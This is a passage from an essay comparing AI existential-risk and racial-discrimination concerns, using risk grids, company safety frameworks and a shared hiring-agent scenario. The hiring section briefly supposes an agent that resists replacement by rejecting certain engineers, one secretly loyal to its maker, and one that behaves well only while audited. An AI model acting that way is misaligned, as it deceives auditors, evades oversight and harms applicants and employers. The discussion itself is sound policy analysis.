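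A racial order that nobody could ever end might qualify as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, depending on what "desirable" means. Suppose a tenth of humanity lived in permanent servitude while everyone else lived better than anyone does now. Someone who adds up welfare could call that future a success, while someone who thinks a desirable future must be just would call it a permanent disaster. Silva and Oduro's complaint about who gets to define catastrophe is strongest here, because the definition leaves open who decides what is desirable.

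It seems better to keep the term "existential risk" and state explicitly that it covers a permanent racial hierarchy. Extending it to every grave harm to a racial group would drop the requirement of permanence, which is the main reason for having a separate term.

### Does extinction outweigh everything else?

The usual argument for putting extinction first is its scale. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If 10 trillion more people would live in the future, the same reduction is worth about 10 million lives.

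The arithmetic correctly compares the size of the harms, but a donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve. A hospital can count the patients who benefit when it fixes a biased program, while nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk from AI. The larger figure also depends on the assumption that possible future people matter as much as living ones, which many philosophers reject.

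The argument supports preventing permanent harms before temporary ones, which does not always mean putting the prevention of extinction ahead of the prevention of racial harm. If a racial order were locked in for millions of years, it would hurt an enormous number of people, and preventing it would matter greatly for the same reason that preventing extinction does.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that both sides use ordinary risk management. They place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, tentatively rating extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and discrimination as almost certain but lower in impact overall. An organisation should respond to each risk in proportion and make sure its responses fit together. A chemical company, for instance, has to prevent spills this year and prepare for long-term changes that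 threaten its whole business. It can reduce a risk, stop the activity that causes it, pass the risk on to someone else, or tolerate it.

This works best for risks that people can survive. A company that wrongly tolerates spills can clean up and change its policy, but nobody could correct a wrong decision to tolerate extinction. A single impact score also hides how harm is distributed, so discrimination that falls entirely on a small minority may look like a moderate problem for society as a whole.

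### Discrimination in company safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks are a practical test of the joint approach. Most set no threshold for discrimination. They do cover cyberattacks, most of which wouldn't end humanity, so companies can't justify leaving out discrimination on the grounds that it wouldn't either. The omission can affect regulation too, because new laws increasingly build on these frameworks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in their assessment of twelve of them for the organisation SaferAI.

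The chip maker Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) does list "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that the most capable models may present, though it says Nvidia was not developing such models at the time. But this hazard doesn't lead to the ethics committee's review as directly as Silva and Oduro suggest. Nvidia puts each model in a class from 1 to 5, set by the highest of its ratings for use, abilities and autonomy. Class 5 models need approval from an independent committee, so the review depends on the kind of model rather than on any racial gap in its results.

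Nvidia also gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, and higher numbers are worse. The table applies the formula to two imaginary hazards.

| | Bias in a hiring agent | Sudden extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 (high) | 1 (very low) |
| Duration | 2 (permanent) | 2 (permanent) |
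| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 1 (hard to detect) | 2 (latent) |
| Predictability | 1 (uniform) | 2 (random) |
| Score | 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20 | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 |

The bias gets the higher score because the formula ignores how many people a hazard hurts, and so avoids the argument from scale. The formula also gives slow harms lower scores than sudden ones, so the same bias would score 32 if it appeared instantly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks would score lower because they build up slowly, the same thing that makes them easy to overlook.

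Cohere (2025), which sells AI models to businesses, covers "possible harms in context" in its framework, and Silva and Oduro report that these include discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. But Cohere says in its announcement of the framework (2025) that it is "not focused on speculative risks". The company seems to have chosen present harms over distant ones rather than combining the two.

### One hiring agent, many employers

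Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten firms that use the same AI agent to choose whom to interview. If ten managers decided separately and each had a 20% chance of interviewing her, she would have an 89% chance of getting at least one interview. If the agent makes the same decision at every firm, her chance is only 20%.

Sharing the agent makes the same bias proportionally more damaging. Suppose she writes in African American English, and this lowers the chance of each favourable decision from 20% to 15%. With separate managers, her chance of an interview falls from 89% to 80%, a loss of about a tenth. With the shared agent, it falls from 20% to 15%, a loss of a quarter.

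Someone worried about loss of control would notice that the agent can read personnel files at a thousand firms. If it had learned to avoid replacement, it could reject security engineers who might recommend a rival product. If its maker had given it a secret loyalty, it could fill sensitive posts with the maker's allies.

| Measure | Effect on racial bias | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
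| Outside audits | Compare matched applicants, including by dialect | Look for hidden aims and misuse of access |
| Incident reports | One firm's discovery warns the others | One firm's discovery warns the others |
| Liability | Compensates applicants and gives the maker a reason to fix the bias | Discourages carelessness, but nobody could collect damages after extinction |
| Several different agents | A biased verdict reaches fewer firms | A failure reaches fewer firms |
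| Removing race from the model's representations | Narrows racial gaps | None |
| Limits on what the agent can access | Little | Reduce the damage it can do |

A shared audit would reassure people worried about racial harm more than people worried about existential risk. If auditors check 10,000 random decisions and find no failures of a certain kind, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That is a very good result if the failure is rejecting someone for her dialect. But a million decisions could still include up to about 300 failures, and even one could be too many if nobody could undo it. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the audit as it does otherwise. Models sometimes recognise bias tests, but an agent with a hidden aim would have a much stronger reason to behave well only while auditors were watching.

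Human oversight may help more with existential risk than with racial harm. Nvidia's scheme puts an agent that acts without a person's approval in class 5, while one with human oversight can be in class 4, which needs only a business leader's approval. A recruiter overseeing the agent might notice it trying to open files it doesn't need. But people in the résumé-screening experiment often went along with a biased AI, so a recruiter's approval might do little to reduce bias.

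Some measures that reduce one risk could increase another. Auditors who check for racial bias need to know applicants' races, but a file listing the race of every applicant at a thousand firms would be very useful to a government that wanted to persecute a minority. A more obedient AI agent would be easier to control, but it would also be more useful to an employer who didn't want Black staff.

### Reasons to stay apart

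Merging the two fields could weaken both. A team with fifty risks to cover might test for racial discrimination only once a year, and its specialists in loss of control might spend their time on problems that employment lawyers understand better. Stix and Maas don't want the communities to merge, and they accept that some projects will matter to only one community. Two teams could, for example, share access to the hiring agent's records but keep separate staff and budgets.

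Some critics have a more basic objection. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Sætra and Danaher, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that Bender, Gebru or Torres would meet with such people to agree on a risk grid. Someone who thinks the wish for superintelligence comes from eugenics would not see a plan for building it safely as a compromise.

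AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, makes a milder objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they think extreme positions on ideas such as superintelligence undermine effective governance. They want policymakers to focus on holding people accountable for AI.

Critics who oppose building any superintelligence, even a safe one, could support the same ban as Yudkowsky and Soares. But the two groups would probably stop agreeing if someone showed how to build one safely.
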